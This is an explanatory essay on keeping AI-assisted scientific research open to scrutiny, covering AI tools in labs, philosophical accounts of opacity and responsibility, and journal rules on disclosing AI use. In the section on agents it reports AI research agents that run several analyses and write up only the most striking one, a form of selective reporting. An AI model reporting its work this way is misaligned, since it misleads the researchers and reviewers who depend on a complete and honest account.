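# Keeping AI-Assisted Scientific Research Open to Scrutiny

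## Scientific scrutiny and the AI tools now used in research

In AI-assisted research, an artificial-intelligence system does part of the scientific work. Scientists use such systems to search the literature, write analysis code, predict measurements, draft proofs and sometimes carry a study from question to manuscript. The practice has spread through laboratories within a few years. Science depends on scrutiny, in which people who can recognize that a claim is wrong, and act on that, examine the claim and how someone reached it. When an AI system supplies some of the reasoning, those people may have less to examine, which makes the results harder to judge.

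### How science examines its own claims

No single body checks scientific claims. Several practices share the work, and each catches errors that the others let through.

Researchers publish their methods so that readers can check the procedure for flaws instead of taking the result on trust. In many fields they now publish data and code as well. Other groups try to replicate the result by repeating the experiment or rerunning the analysis. Before publication, a journal editor usually sends the manuscript to a few specialists for peer review. After publication, critics with other interests, such as a rival group with a competing theory, have good reason to look for weak steps that the authors would prefer not to find. The authors also put their names on the paper, which makes them responsible for answering questions about it and, if necessary, withdrawing it.

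In Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), an account of a meeting at that Seattle research institute, the journal editor Abraham Flaxman described a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them. The researcher investigated, concluded that the flag was correct, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The retraction still required a person who could judge whether the error was real and whose name was on the paper.

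Peer review was under strain before AI tools arrived. Noble (2026), a biomedical engineer who chaired the Royal Society's working group on AI in science, notes in the essay *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that there are too few reviewers for the number of submissions and that reviewers struggle to detect fraud. Papers that feature AI models add another difficulty, because reviewers cannot verify the models by reproducing them. They rely instead on the authors' description and, where possible, on comparisons with other published models on common data. According to Noble, few journals insist on more than an accuracy figure and sometimes an explanation of the model's behaviour. A paper can therefore pass review even though nobody outside the authors' group has run the model.

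### Some vocabulary

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote out. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit these examples, which are called training data. The developers then check whether the model has learned something general by trying it on test data, which are examples not used in training. CASP, a protein-structure prediction competition that began in 1994, uses as test data proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. A good score on test data is evidence of how a model will perform on similar cases, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on unusual ones.

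A language model is trained on very large amounts of text, most of it from the internet, to predict the next word in a sequence. Rockefeller University's *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science* explains that this training is enough for the model to answer questions and hold a conversation. The prompt is whatever the user gives the model, such as a question, instructions or attached files.

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model can output a command, such as one to run a program or search a database. Software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step, repeating this until the task ends. A log records these steps in time order. A complete log includes the attempts that the agent abandoned.

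### What predictors, assistants and agents hand back

For someone checking AI-assisted research, it is useful to distinguish the tools by what they return. A predictor returns a value or a structure, an assistant returns text or code on request, and an AI research agent returns a finished study or a large piece of one. Suppose, for example, that a microbiologist wants to know whether a certain mutation in a bacterial protein protects bacteria against an antibiotic.

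The microbiologist begins with a predictor. The best-known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *AI in Science*, a Google study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 2,600 specialised models, for uses from materials discovery to weather forecasting. She enters the mutated protein's sequence and receives a set of coordinates in which the pocket that binds the drug looks narrower. The machine has now made the inference from evidence to a value. Previously, she or a colleague would have grown crystals of the protein and worked back from X-ray images to its shape, and could have defended each stage.

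Now she cannot see why the model placed the atoms where it did. The answer depends on internal numbers fitted to thousands of other proteins, a case of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. The prediction may reflect her mutation, or it may be close to the familiar shape of the ordinary protein, with a little noise. The picture looks equally convincing either way. She can still compare the prediction with a measurement.

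Next she turns to an assistant such as ChatGPT to analyse an experiment. She has grown 240 strains in the antibiotic, 120 with the mutation and 120 without. An instrument recorded how dense each culture became and left a blank where nothing grew. She asks for code to compare the two groups, and the assistant's code starts by deleting rows with missing values. This step is routine in many analyses, but here it removes the strains that the antibiotic killed.

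Suppose 12 of 120 mutant strains and 60 of 120 ordinary strains died, and the survivors in both groups reached an average density of 0.80. If the code counts the dead strains as zero, the average is 0.72 for the mutants and 0.40 for the ordinary strains. If it deletes them, both averages are 0.80 and the mutation appears to have no effect.

This time, the AI took over the reasoning needed to work out a procedure. The essay from Rockefeller University gives a real, harmless example. Its writer, who used ChatGPT for programming as an undergraduate, no longer had to draw out the linear algebra by hand before coding a series of matrix operations. Working out the steps by hand raises questions like "what does a blank mean?", which someone who receives working code may never encounter. Still, the microbiologist is better placed here than with the predictor, because the fatal choice is in a line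 of code that she can read if she opens the file.

Finally she gives the raw readings and the question to an agent, which returns a manuscript with figures, code and a discussion. She has now handed over many more decisions, including how to treat the blanks, which antibiotic doses to include, when to stop and what to report. Suppose the agent ran nine versions of the analysis and wrote up the one with the largest difference. Every number in the manuscript may be correct for that version, but the other eight appear only in the log, if the software kept one. Without them, neither she nor a reviewer can tell whether the finding is solid or was picked from the nine by luck. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues identified this kind of selective reporting, among other faults, in real agents.

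Such agents exist and are often called "AI scientists". Undark describes Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, which produced four papers with varying amounts of human input; three passed double-blind peer review for an AI conference. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, searched the literature for a drug candidate against a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Many agents do not carry out a whole study. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper survey of the field, reports a July test in which an agent called Biomni planned a gene-editing experiment from the DNA sequence to the final check on whether the insertion had worked. People still had to do the bench work, where unforeseen problems arise.

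### Augmentation and automation

Researchers often describe these tools as aids to human thought, and some of the experts in Undark's article compare AI scientists to a microscope or a telescope. This kind of use is called augmentation, where the system extends a researcher's reasoning and the researcher still judges the result. In automation, the result goes into the study without that judgement. The microscope comparison suits a predictor fairly well but fits an agent badly, because an agent can also select which results go into the paper.

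Whether an assistant augments or automates a researcher's reasoning, however, depends more on what the researcher does than on the software. If the microbiologist reads the line of code that deletes the blanks, asks what a blank stands for and corrects the code, she has used the assistant to augment her own reasoning. If she runs the code and copies the result, she has automated a scientific decision, even though the model, prompt and output are the same. This can happen without her deciding to do it, for example if she checked carefully in March but had stopped by June because the code had always worked.

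A case in 张's article shows how much a result can depend on a scientist checking the AI's work. A molecular geneticist at Stanford gave an agent called Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. At first Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the scientist corrected this, the analysis found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before. Ai2's system, AutoDiscovery, similarly produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until cancer researchers supplied the context.

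The best available data on how often scientists check AI output come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a free ChatGPT plan. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request demanded more expertise. This is mildly reassuring, but follow-up messages are a rough measure of checking. They leave out checks made outside the chat, such as testing code on a case with a known answer, and include requests to rephrase a paragraph, which involve little checking.

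The time and expense of checking results probably explain part of the pattern. At the Ai2 meeting, Hoifung Poon, of the biotechnology company Recursion, distinguished tedious jobs that people already know how to do, such as structuring records, from requests for a new mechanism or an unexpected experiment. People can verify the tedious jobs fairly easily, but the new ideas often need further analysis and replication before anyone knows whether they hold up. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, makes a similar distinction between fields. In mathematics and program search, verifying a candidate answer takes almost no effort, whereas in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Researchers are therefore likely to be most tempted to skip the check where a mistake would also take longest to surface. A researcher who skips it may even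 feel better informed, which is the danger behind the phrase "illusions of understanding".

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment on the preprint platform alphaXiv in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, each with code and data. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, so readers can trace those numbers to their source. Conditions were favourable because most of the experiments concerned small language models and anyone could test a result by running code. Even so, people had to go through the studies separately to decide which results deserved attention, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026),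 a Russian news report on the experiment.

Noble expects assistive tools, tuned to the needs and data of one scientific field, to remain the most common kind of AI tool in research for the foreseeable future. The 2026 surveys mostly fit that expectation.

### How much scientists use these tools in late 2026

AI use is now common among scientists who answer surveys, and they mostly use assistants. Nearly all the figures are self-reported, and several come from companies that sell the tools.

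In the Google study by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly half of more than 600 surveyed scientists said they use some form of AI every day. They estimated that it saves them almost seven hours a week, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying outputs. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. That is the company's own count, and it includes students and engineers.

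Reading and writing make up more than half of the average academic scientist's ChatGPT use in the messages that Liao and colleagues analysed. About 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. They asked the model to propose the research question in about 23 per cent of the idea-related messages, and to refine an idea they already had in a further 36 per cent. In the study's survey of 251 scientists, about 45 per cent said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's usefulness, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

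*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays *Nature*'s coverage of a study of how scientists use ChatGPT and lists the study's weaknesses. The participants had signed up because AI interested them. Software classified the messages and, for privacy, no person read them, so nobody could check the classifications by hand. The study had not been peer reviewed. It found that more than a quarter of the scientists used AI to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

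Two surveys from outside the AI laboratories suggest that scientists use general-purpose AI tools more than specialised ones. HSE University in Moscow questioned 1,209 Russian scientists in May 2026. *Масштабы и направления использования ИИ российскими учеными* (CNews, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of them use AI in their work, 84 per cent use generative services such as chatbots, and only 27 per cent use specialised tools. The publisher Springer Nature, which also develops AI products, received 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies in March. Its *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that nearly half of the respondents frequently use AI to gather information and edit text, and that general-purpose models accounted for 75.9 per cent of all the tools they mentioned. The scientists in Google's survey, by contrast, used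 specialised models about as much as coding assistants. The samples and questions differ too much to establish which proportion holds for science as a whole.

These figures count users and do not measure how much of a given paper came from AI. The paper may not disclose it either. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few declare it, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says in 许's article. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, says it is an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in published work.

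An editor who receives the microbiologist's manuscript therefore has limited knowledge of how she made it, and faces three questions. What would it mean for the paper to be scrutable, that is, for a particular reader to be able to examine a particular claim with the time and resources they have? What do the standards of her field require of a tool that supplied a protein structure, chose how to treat the blanks or wrote the discussion? And how well do the checks work, as measured by how often a checker finds an error planted in such a study?

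## What it means for AI-assisted research to be scrutable

Computer scientists and philosophers have given several accounts of what it takes for people to examine a machine's work. An editor would ask for different things depending on which account they followed, and an invented example shows the differences.

Suppose a research group trains a neural network to label images of tumours from two hospitals as malignant or benign. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. Hospital A is a cancer centre, and its scanner prints a small ruler in the corner of every image. Hospital B sees mostly harmless growths, and its scanner prints no ruler. The group tests the network on 1,000 new images from each hospital and checks its labels against biopsies,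 in which a pathologist examined tissue from the tumour. The biopsies show that 900 of the tumours from A and 100 of those from B are malignant. The network labels 1,800 of the 2,000 images correctly, so the group reports an accuracy of 90 per cent.

In fact the network responds only to the ruler. It labels every image from A malignant and every image from B benign, and is right 900 times at each hospital. At a third hospital, whose scanner prints no ruler, it would miss every cancer. This kind of error is usually called a shortcut. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a similar case, in which a network classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information that got into the images by mistake. A useful account of scrutability should specify what readers of the group's paper would need in order to discover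 the ruler.

### Software that its users can inspect and correct

The word "scrutable" was already used in computing in the 1990s, when Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, applied it to user models, the information a program holds about a person so that it can adapt to them. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) describes a hypothetical reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her. If Jane wonders why it offered her an item about a Flipper film, she should be able to look up the interest in such films that the program has recorded for her and the evidence for it, such as her high ratings for other children's films about animals.

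Teaching software raises the same issue, because it adapts to a learner model, its record of what the learner knows. In *Learner Control*, Kay considers a learner model scrutable when the learner can see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. Many programs displayed a progress chart, which she considers a good first step that gives only limited access. She also wants learners to be able to correct the model and experiment with it, for example by changing it to describe a far more knowledgeable person and watching how the teaching changes. Access alone may not be enough, because a learner who finds the entry "minuend" in a model of their arithmetic cannot judge it without knowing that the minuend is the number from which another is subtracted.

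A later handbook chapter on AI in education, *Scrutable AIED*, treats scrutability more as a matter of how much work a learner must do to understand the parts of a system they care about, and it proposes questions that the learner should be able to answer. Designers of recommendation software still use the word much as Kay did. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a description of each user's tastes, and a second model used it to predict the user's ratings. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) repeats the work with openly available models and describes how users could edit their descriptions, for instance by deleting a dislike the model wrongly inferred.

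Correction is easy to arrange in these cases because Jane knows best what she likes. Nobody has that kind of authority over whether a tumour is malignant, and nobody can usefully edit the tumour network's weights by hand. Kay's what-if experiment is more useful here, though the reader must first suspect the rulers. A reader who has the network and the images can then cover the rulers with a grey patch and run the network again, and all 1,000 labels from hospital A will change from malignant to benign.

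### Opacity to a person at a time

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. Ordinary opacity goes away when the person learns more. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all those elements. Humphreys thought that scientific simulations were already essentially opaque to humans, because they ran too fast and were too complex for any person or group to follow.

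The definition is relative to a person, so the network's code can be opaque to a surgeon and clear to a programmer. Timing also matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to language models and asks whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to use them. A surgeon who receives a full account of a label a week after operating could not have used it during the operation. One of Schliesser's readers objected that, on this view, refrigerators and phones would count as opaque, since few people know how they work. Schliesser answered that whether they do depends on the circumstances and on who is responsible.

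Neural networks pose a difficulty beyond speed. In most scientific models, a variable stands for something, such as the diameter of a tumour. According to Ratti's account of Humphreys's later work, a deep network represents each feature across many units, and each unit helps represent many features. No single number in the tumour network stands for "ruler", so the group that built it could read every weight without learning whether it relied on the ruler in the corner of the image.

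Essential opacity is still a poor test for an editor to apply. A network that responded to the shape of the cells would be just as opaque as the one that responds to the ruler, so an editor using the test would reject both. The test is also stricter than necessary, because a reader can discover that the network responds to the ruler while knowing almost nothing else about what happens inside it.

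### Algorithm, code and run

Readers who cannot know everything about a system can still ask which part of it they need to see. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2022) distinguishes three forms of transparency: transparency of the algorithm, of the code that realises it, and of the way that code runs on particular hardware and data. Creel proposes that scientists look for the form most useful for their task, and rejects the view that they should treat an opaque system as a mere instrument.

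In the tumour study, the algorithm is a standard textbook training procedure, and the code may be faultless. The evidence about the ruler is in the details of the run: which images went in, where they came from and what label each one received. Sorting the 200 errors by hospital shows that all 100 at A are false alarms and all 100 at B are missed cancers, which is a very odd pattern for a network that has learned to recognise tumours.

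A group that publishes its code but withholds its images, perhaps to protect patients, therefore leaves out what the reader needs in this case. In other studies the code is enough. The microbiologist whose assistant deleted the blank readings could have found the mistake by reading one line of code. But only a record of the run would show the eight analyses that her agent discarded.

### Whether scientists keep control

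Humphreys concluded more broadly from opacity that computational science pushes people away from the centre of knowledge production. In Ratti's reconstruction of the argument, scientists normally translate what a machine does into the terms of their own field, then judge it by the field's standards. But a deep network constructs its own internal representations, some of which may not match any human concept. Where the translation fails, scientists have to accept or reject results that they cannot assess in their own terms.

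Ratti defines control by two conditions, adapted from a debate about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* holds when a tool meets the methodological standards that the field accepts, and scientists can establish that it does. *Tracing* holds when at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the result came about. For example, biologists track the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA, by checking each step against current benchmarks. They trace it when one of them can explain how the final product arose. Both conditions can be met to different degrees. The tumour network fails on tracking because its labels depend on a ruler rather than on anything a pathologist would accept as a sign of cancer. It also fails on tracing as long as nobody can explain what produced the labels.

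He then argues that Humphreys overstates the loss, because opacity hinders some scientific aims but not others. To explain a cancer, a biologist needs to know which parts of the cell act on which others, and a model with a very large number of features cannot provide that knowledge. But if the aim is to sort tumours into molecular classes, the biologist can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model produced them.

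People also make most of the decisions that shape a machine-learning system, Ratti argues. They define the problem, choose and clean the data, and decide what counts as good performance. One common measure of performance combines precision (P), the share of tumours labelled malignant that really are, with recall (R), the share of malignant tumours that the network catches:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

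The researcher chooses β, and a value above 1 gives more weight to recall. If one network has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, and another has these figures reversed, both score 0.72 with β = 1. With β = 2, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. The choice of network therefore depends on how much worse someone judges a missed cancer to be than a false alarm.

Both replies are sound, but neither would have caught the ruler. The group did compare its labels with laboratory measurements from 2,000 biopsies, and the network passed. The overall accuracy hid the ruler, which the group would have found by sorting the errors by hospital or trying images from a third one. Control over β also does not help with a fault in the data. The human choice that caused the problem was to pool images from two very different hospitals, and the group may not have noticed that it was making a choice.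 Ratti's argument is most useful as advice on where to look, since people made these decisions and can be asked about them.

Ratti warns that machine-learning tools also help set the standards by which biologists judge them. Molecular biologists have traditionally aimed to explain how things work, but these tools are good at prediction and classification, so biologists who use them tend to drift towards questions of that kind. He thinks all scientific methods probably influence standards in this way to some extent. A reviewer could check every claim in the tumour paper and still not notice that the group had stopped asking why some tumours are malignant.

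### Who answers for an opaque tool

Ratti asks whether at least some scientists can judge a tool. Everyone else depends on those scientists, and the most direct challenge to AI-based science concerns this dependence. Koskinen (2023) makes this challenge in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. She starts from a view widely held in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things together, and her argument has five premises.

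1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. A radiologist who co-writes the tumour paper may be unable to judge its statistics.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if it rests on trust, which the community keeps in check through training, documentation and peer review. Trust is more than reliance. A colleague can betray it, whereas a thermometer can only disappoint. Only someone who can answer for their actions is a proper object of trust.
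3. Instruments cannot answer for anything. A scientist may use one without understanding it, provided that some trustworthy person does understand it and takes responsibility for it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers in this way.
4. To take full responsibility for an instrument, a person must be able to grasp fully how it works.
5. Nobody can fully grasp how an essentially opaque AI tool works, and that includes its developers.

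So nobody can take full responsibility for such a tool. The chain of trust breaks when a scientist depends on it, because the tool cannot be trusted and there is no trustworthy person behind it.

Koskinen considers several solutions to this problem. One is computational reliabilism, the view that a well-tested record of success justifies relying on an opaque process. She thinks this describes scientists' practice well but doesn't address who is responsible. Another solution treats the scientist and the tool as a single extended agent, in which the human watches for errors. She replies that a scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake. She does accept using opaque tools to generate hypotheses, provided that researchers justify those hypotheses by other means.

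The published reply is Peters (2024), *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. Peters first narrows premise 5, pointing out that many of the models scientists use, such as decision trees and linear regression, are not opaque and often perform about as well as complex ones on well-structured data with meaningful features. This is a fair correction to Koskinen's title, but it barely applies to the tumour network, whose data are raw pixels.

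Peters mainly disputes premise 4. He argues that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean understanding all the relevant elements of how it works, or it can mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first, stronger meaning, and Peters offers two examples against it. Parents are responsible for the damage that a three-year-old does, although they do not know what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists are also partly opaque to themselves and to each other, so under the stronger meaning no researcher could take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

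The parent example proves little, because liability rules determine who pays for a broken window and give nobody a reason to believe the child. The researcher example is much more damaging. Koskinen, who had anticipated something like it, holds that science does not accept a private thought process as a justification, so the researcher has to offer a public justification that others can examine separately. Peters responds that people's stated reasons are often after-the-fact rationalisations, and that software can produce such rationalisations for a neural network too.

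The two kinds of rationalisation are less alike than he suggests. If a pathologist says that the cell nuclei are irregular, her colleagues can check the slide, whether or not a hunch came first. But if a program's explanation is that the network responded to the edge of the tumour, someone has to test that on the network, because the slide doesn't show what the network responded to.

Even so, Peters has shown that premise 4 is too strong. Koskinen needs only a weaker premise, that someone must be able to find out when the tool goes wrong in this particular use and must have the duty to do so. With that premise, whether the chain of trust breaks depends on what people in a given laboratory have done. It broke in the tumour group because nobody checked the images for differences between the hospitals. Peters himself says that developers, companies and scientists have not yet agreed on ways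 to document the design choices behind scientific AI systems. Koskinen's conclusion may therefore be true of much current practice, although her argument for it fails.

Learning when a tool goes wrong includes investigating its failures afterwards. Schliesser agrees that relying on a language model resembles relying on a human expert, but he worries about what happens after a failure. Air crash investigators have flight recorders, and he sees no equivalent for language models. An AI research agent's log fills part of this gap, but it does not show what inside the model led to each command.

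### Judging the output or judging the process

A reader can check a result by examining the result itself or how it was produced. Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* for research on making AI systems behave as intended, but it applies to any field. A physicist can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and trying to follow the claims (output-focused evaluation). Someone who cannot follow them can consider the authors' reputation and the peer review (process-focused evaluation).

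People usually mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect, Bob, partly because Bob would have trouble inventing it. If Bob could invent it easily, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of AI-written manuscripts face a similar problem. Fluent prose and orderly figures used to be weak evidence that a person had taken care over the work, but a language model can now produce both for a careless study.

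People can evaluate the process without reading the network's weights. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system performs as tasks become less like those it trained on. If it trained on easy physics problems and also does well on harder ones that people can still mark, this is some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to mark. The tumour group could similarly test the network at a third hospital, where biopsies are available, before anyone uses it at a fourth, where they are not.

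How far output-focused evaluation can go depends on the kind of work. It is easiest where a single number measures improvement. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, the questions are less crisp, but experiments and mathematical checks still constrain the answers. Conceptual research has neither, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. His examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements persist much longer than in the empirical sciences. Work belongs in this class because of how it has to be evaluated, however much conceptual insight went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity required such insight but falls outside the class because others could test its predictions.

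Suppose an AI research agent looks at the tumour data and proposes that doctors treat malignancy as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no. A biopsy can't settle whether they should. Readers would ordinarily rely on what they know about the author, but Carlsmith points out that evidence of an honest attempt to do good research is harder to get for an AI system than for a colleague. He also grants that philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers. A reader may therefore be able to tell that the agent's argument is competent but not whether it is right.

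### A working definition

The definition used from here on is a synthesis of these accounts, and none of their authors gives it in this form:

A claim in AI-assisted research is scrutable to a particular reader if that reader can examine the claim and how the researchers reached it well enough to find a serious error, and can act on what they find. The reader must be able to do this with the access and resources they actually have.

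Acting on an error may mean correcting the analysis, rejecting the manuscript or publishing a criticism. The definition applies to individual claims because readers can often check some claims in a paper but not others. The table applies the definition to the tumour study, using invented but plausible costs.

| Claim | Reader and access | Cost of checking | Scrutable to this reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
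| The network labelled 1,800 of 2,000 test images correctly | Reviewer with the network, the images and the biopsy results | An afternoon | Yes |
| The network labelled 1,800 of 2,000 test images correctly | Reviewer with only the manuscript | No amount of work is enough | No |
| The network works at other hospitals | Rival group with the network and 1,000 biopsied images of its own | A few days | Yes |
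| The network works at other hospitals | Small clinic with the network but no biopsied images | A year or more to collect them | No |
| The network has found a new visual sign of cancer | Pathologist with the labels but no description of the sign | Unknown | No |

A reviewer who checked only the first claim would correctly confirm it. The ruler makes the claim about other hospitals false, so a reader has to check that claim to find the problem. The last row would change if someone described the sign, for example as a certain texture at the edge of the tumour. Pathologists could then look for it without the network.

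"Explainable" and "scrutable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A program might explain a label by shading the parts of the image that most affected it, and if it shaded the ruler, the reader would have the answer at once. But Koskinen notes that when a second model explains an opaque one, nothing guarantees that the explanation matches how the first model reached its result, so the explanation also needs checking. A surgeon who can order a biopsy can check a label without any explanation of it.

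Reproducing a result is also different from scrutinizing it. Anyone who runs the group's code on the group's images will get 1,800 correct labels and reproduce the shortcut too. The shared code and images make scrutiny easier, because a reader can cover the rulers or sort the errors by hospital.

A tool can also be reliable without being scrutable. A company could sell a network that is right 99 times in 100 and let no outsider test it. If the ruler network were published with all its images and records, it would be open to scrutiny but still unreliable. Ratti makes a similar point about control, which improves the chances of spotting a problem but does not guarantee success.

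An editor needs to know whether the reviewers she has can check a paper, and an archive that would take them a month to work through does not help her much. The definition therefore makes the same paper less scrutable when reviewers have less time, which some readers may dislike. A more serious danger is that authors will call a paper scrutable because a convenient reader could check it, such as a well-funded laboratory with its own biopsies, so the journal should name the reader. If it names a reviewer with one free afternoon, the tumour group can meet the requirement for its claim about other hospitals with little extra work, by releasing the 2,000 labels and biopsy results with a column giving the hospital for each image.

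## What scientific standards require of AI tools

Once a journal decides which reader must be able to check a paper, it must also decide what the authors owe that reader. Scientists' ordinary ways of checking each other suggest five requirements. Authors should disclose where they used AI, and a person should take responsibility for the result. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the work. The authors should have tested the tool on the kind of task they used it for, and critics should be able to get what they need to challenge the findings.

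Journals' AI rules are detailed on disclosure and authorship but much less so on validation and access, the requirements most likely to reveal that a model relied on the ruler in the tumour images. The table lists evidence that a reviewer could ask for under each requirement.

| Requirement | Evidence that meets it | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | A statement of the tool, version, date and task, precise enough to locate the affected part of the study | No statement, or one that mentions only help with language |
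| A responsible human author | A named author who checked each AI contribution and can answer questions about it | Every author accepts responsibility, but none has read the code |
| Reproducibility | Saved prompts, outputs, code and settings, with repeat runs where answers vary | The paper names a model that has since changed |
| Validation for the purpose | Error rates on cases like those in the study, measured against a trusted answer | A good score on a different task |
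| Access for critics | Data, code and logs that an outsider can obtain and afford to use | Files that only the authors, or a very rich laboratory, can run |

### Disclosure of use

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it asks people who use AI to disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose". Authors should do so in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". According to Library Learning Space (2025), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) now advises journals to retract papers when they find misrepresentation, including undisclosed AI use.

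Some publishers want more detail. BMJ, a medical publisher, asks authors what AI they used, why and how, including in any earlier work of theirs that the new paper builds on. In *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, the Royal Society asks which elements of the work AI generated. Some American funders have asked for less. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* reports that the National Science Foundation suggests mentioning AI use in project descriptions, while the Department of Defense has no specific disclosure rule for research.

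The microbiologist with the antibiotic data could satisfy the journals by disclosing that ChatGPT wrote the code that compares her two groups of strains, and by giving the version and the date she used it. If she disclosed only that AI had improved the manuscript's readability, she would break the journals' rules, because a reviewer would have no reason to check the code.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk into green, amber and red. It allows green uses, such as polishing language. It allows amber uses, such as asking AI for a suitable statistical test, if a person verifies the output and the paper discloses the use. It prohibits red uses, such as presenting an AI-generated analysis as human work.

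These categories can be hard to apply. The publisher lists "data cleaning and deduplication" as green, but the assistant's code was cleaning data when it deleted the blanks and hid the effect of the mutation. Green uses are not supposed to influence scientific judgement, so a careful author would treat this one as amber, but an author who had not read the code would not know to reclassify it. The red category also covers "opaque" AI use. This makes more sense as a ban on hiding what the authors did with the tool, because a ban on models whose inner workings are opaque would exclude every paper that uses AlphaFold.

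An earlier Springer policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy editing from disclosure, but the publisher's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) reports that editors of these journals see a lack of clarity about when and how authors should disclose AI use.

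Most authors who use AI appear not to disclose it. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found disclosures in only 5.7 per cent of 25,114 manuscripts, although earlier studies had estimated AI use at 28 to 76 per cent. The real gap may be smaller, because researchers who report using AI in a survey may not have used it for every manuscript.

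He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70 per cent of 5,114 highly cited journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. They also searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (about 0.1 per cent) disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that AI-written text was then about 40 times as common as disclosure. AI-written text had also spread as quickly in journals with a policy as in those without one.

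He and Bu's method cannot distinguish drafting from grammar correction, and some journals collect disclosures in cover letters that readers never see. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose their use of AI. It ran detection software on its submissions and found probable AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25 per cent of authors disclosed their use of AI. Evanko, who works at the association, reports that the software produced almost no false positives.

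He also found that editors were much more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI text. Those manuscripts may have been weaker, but authors who hear of the pattern still have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) also suggests embarrassment as a possible cause of low disclosure.

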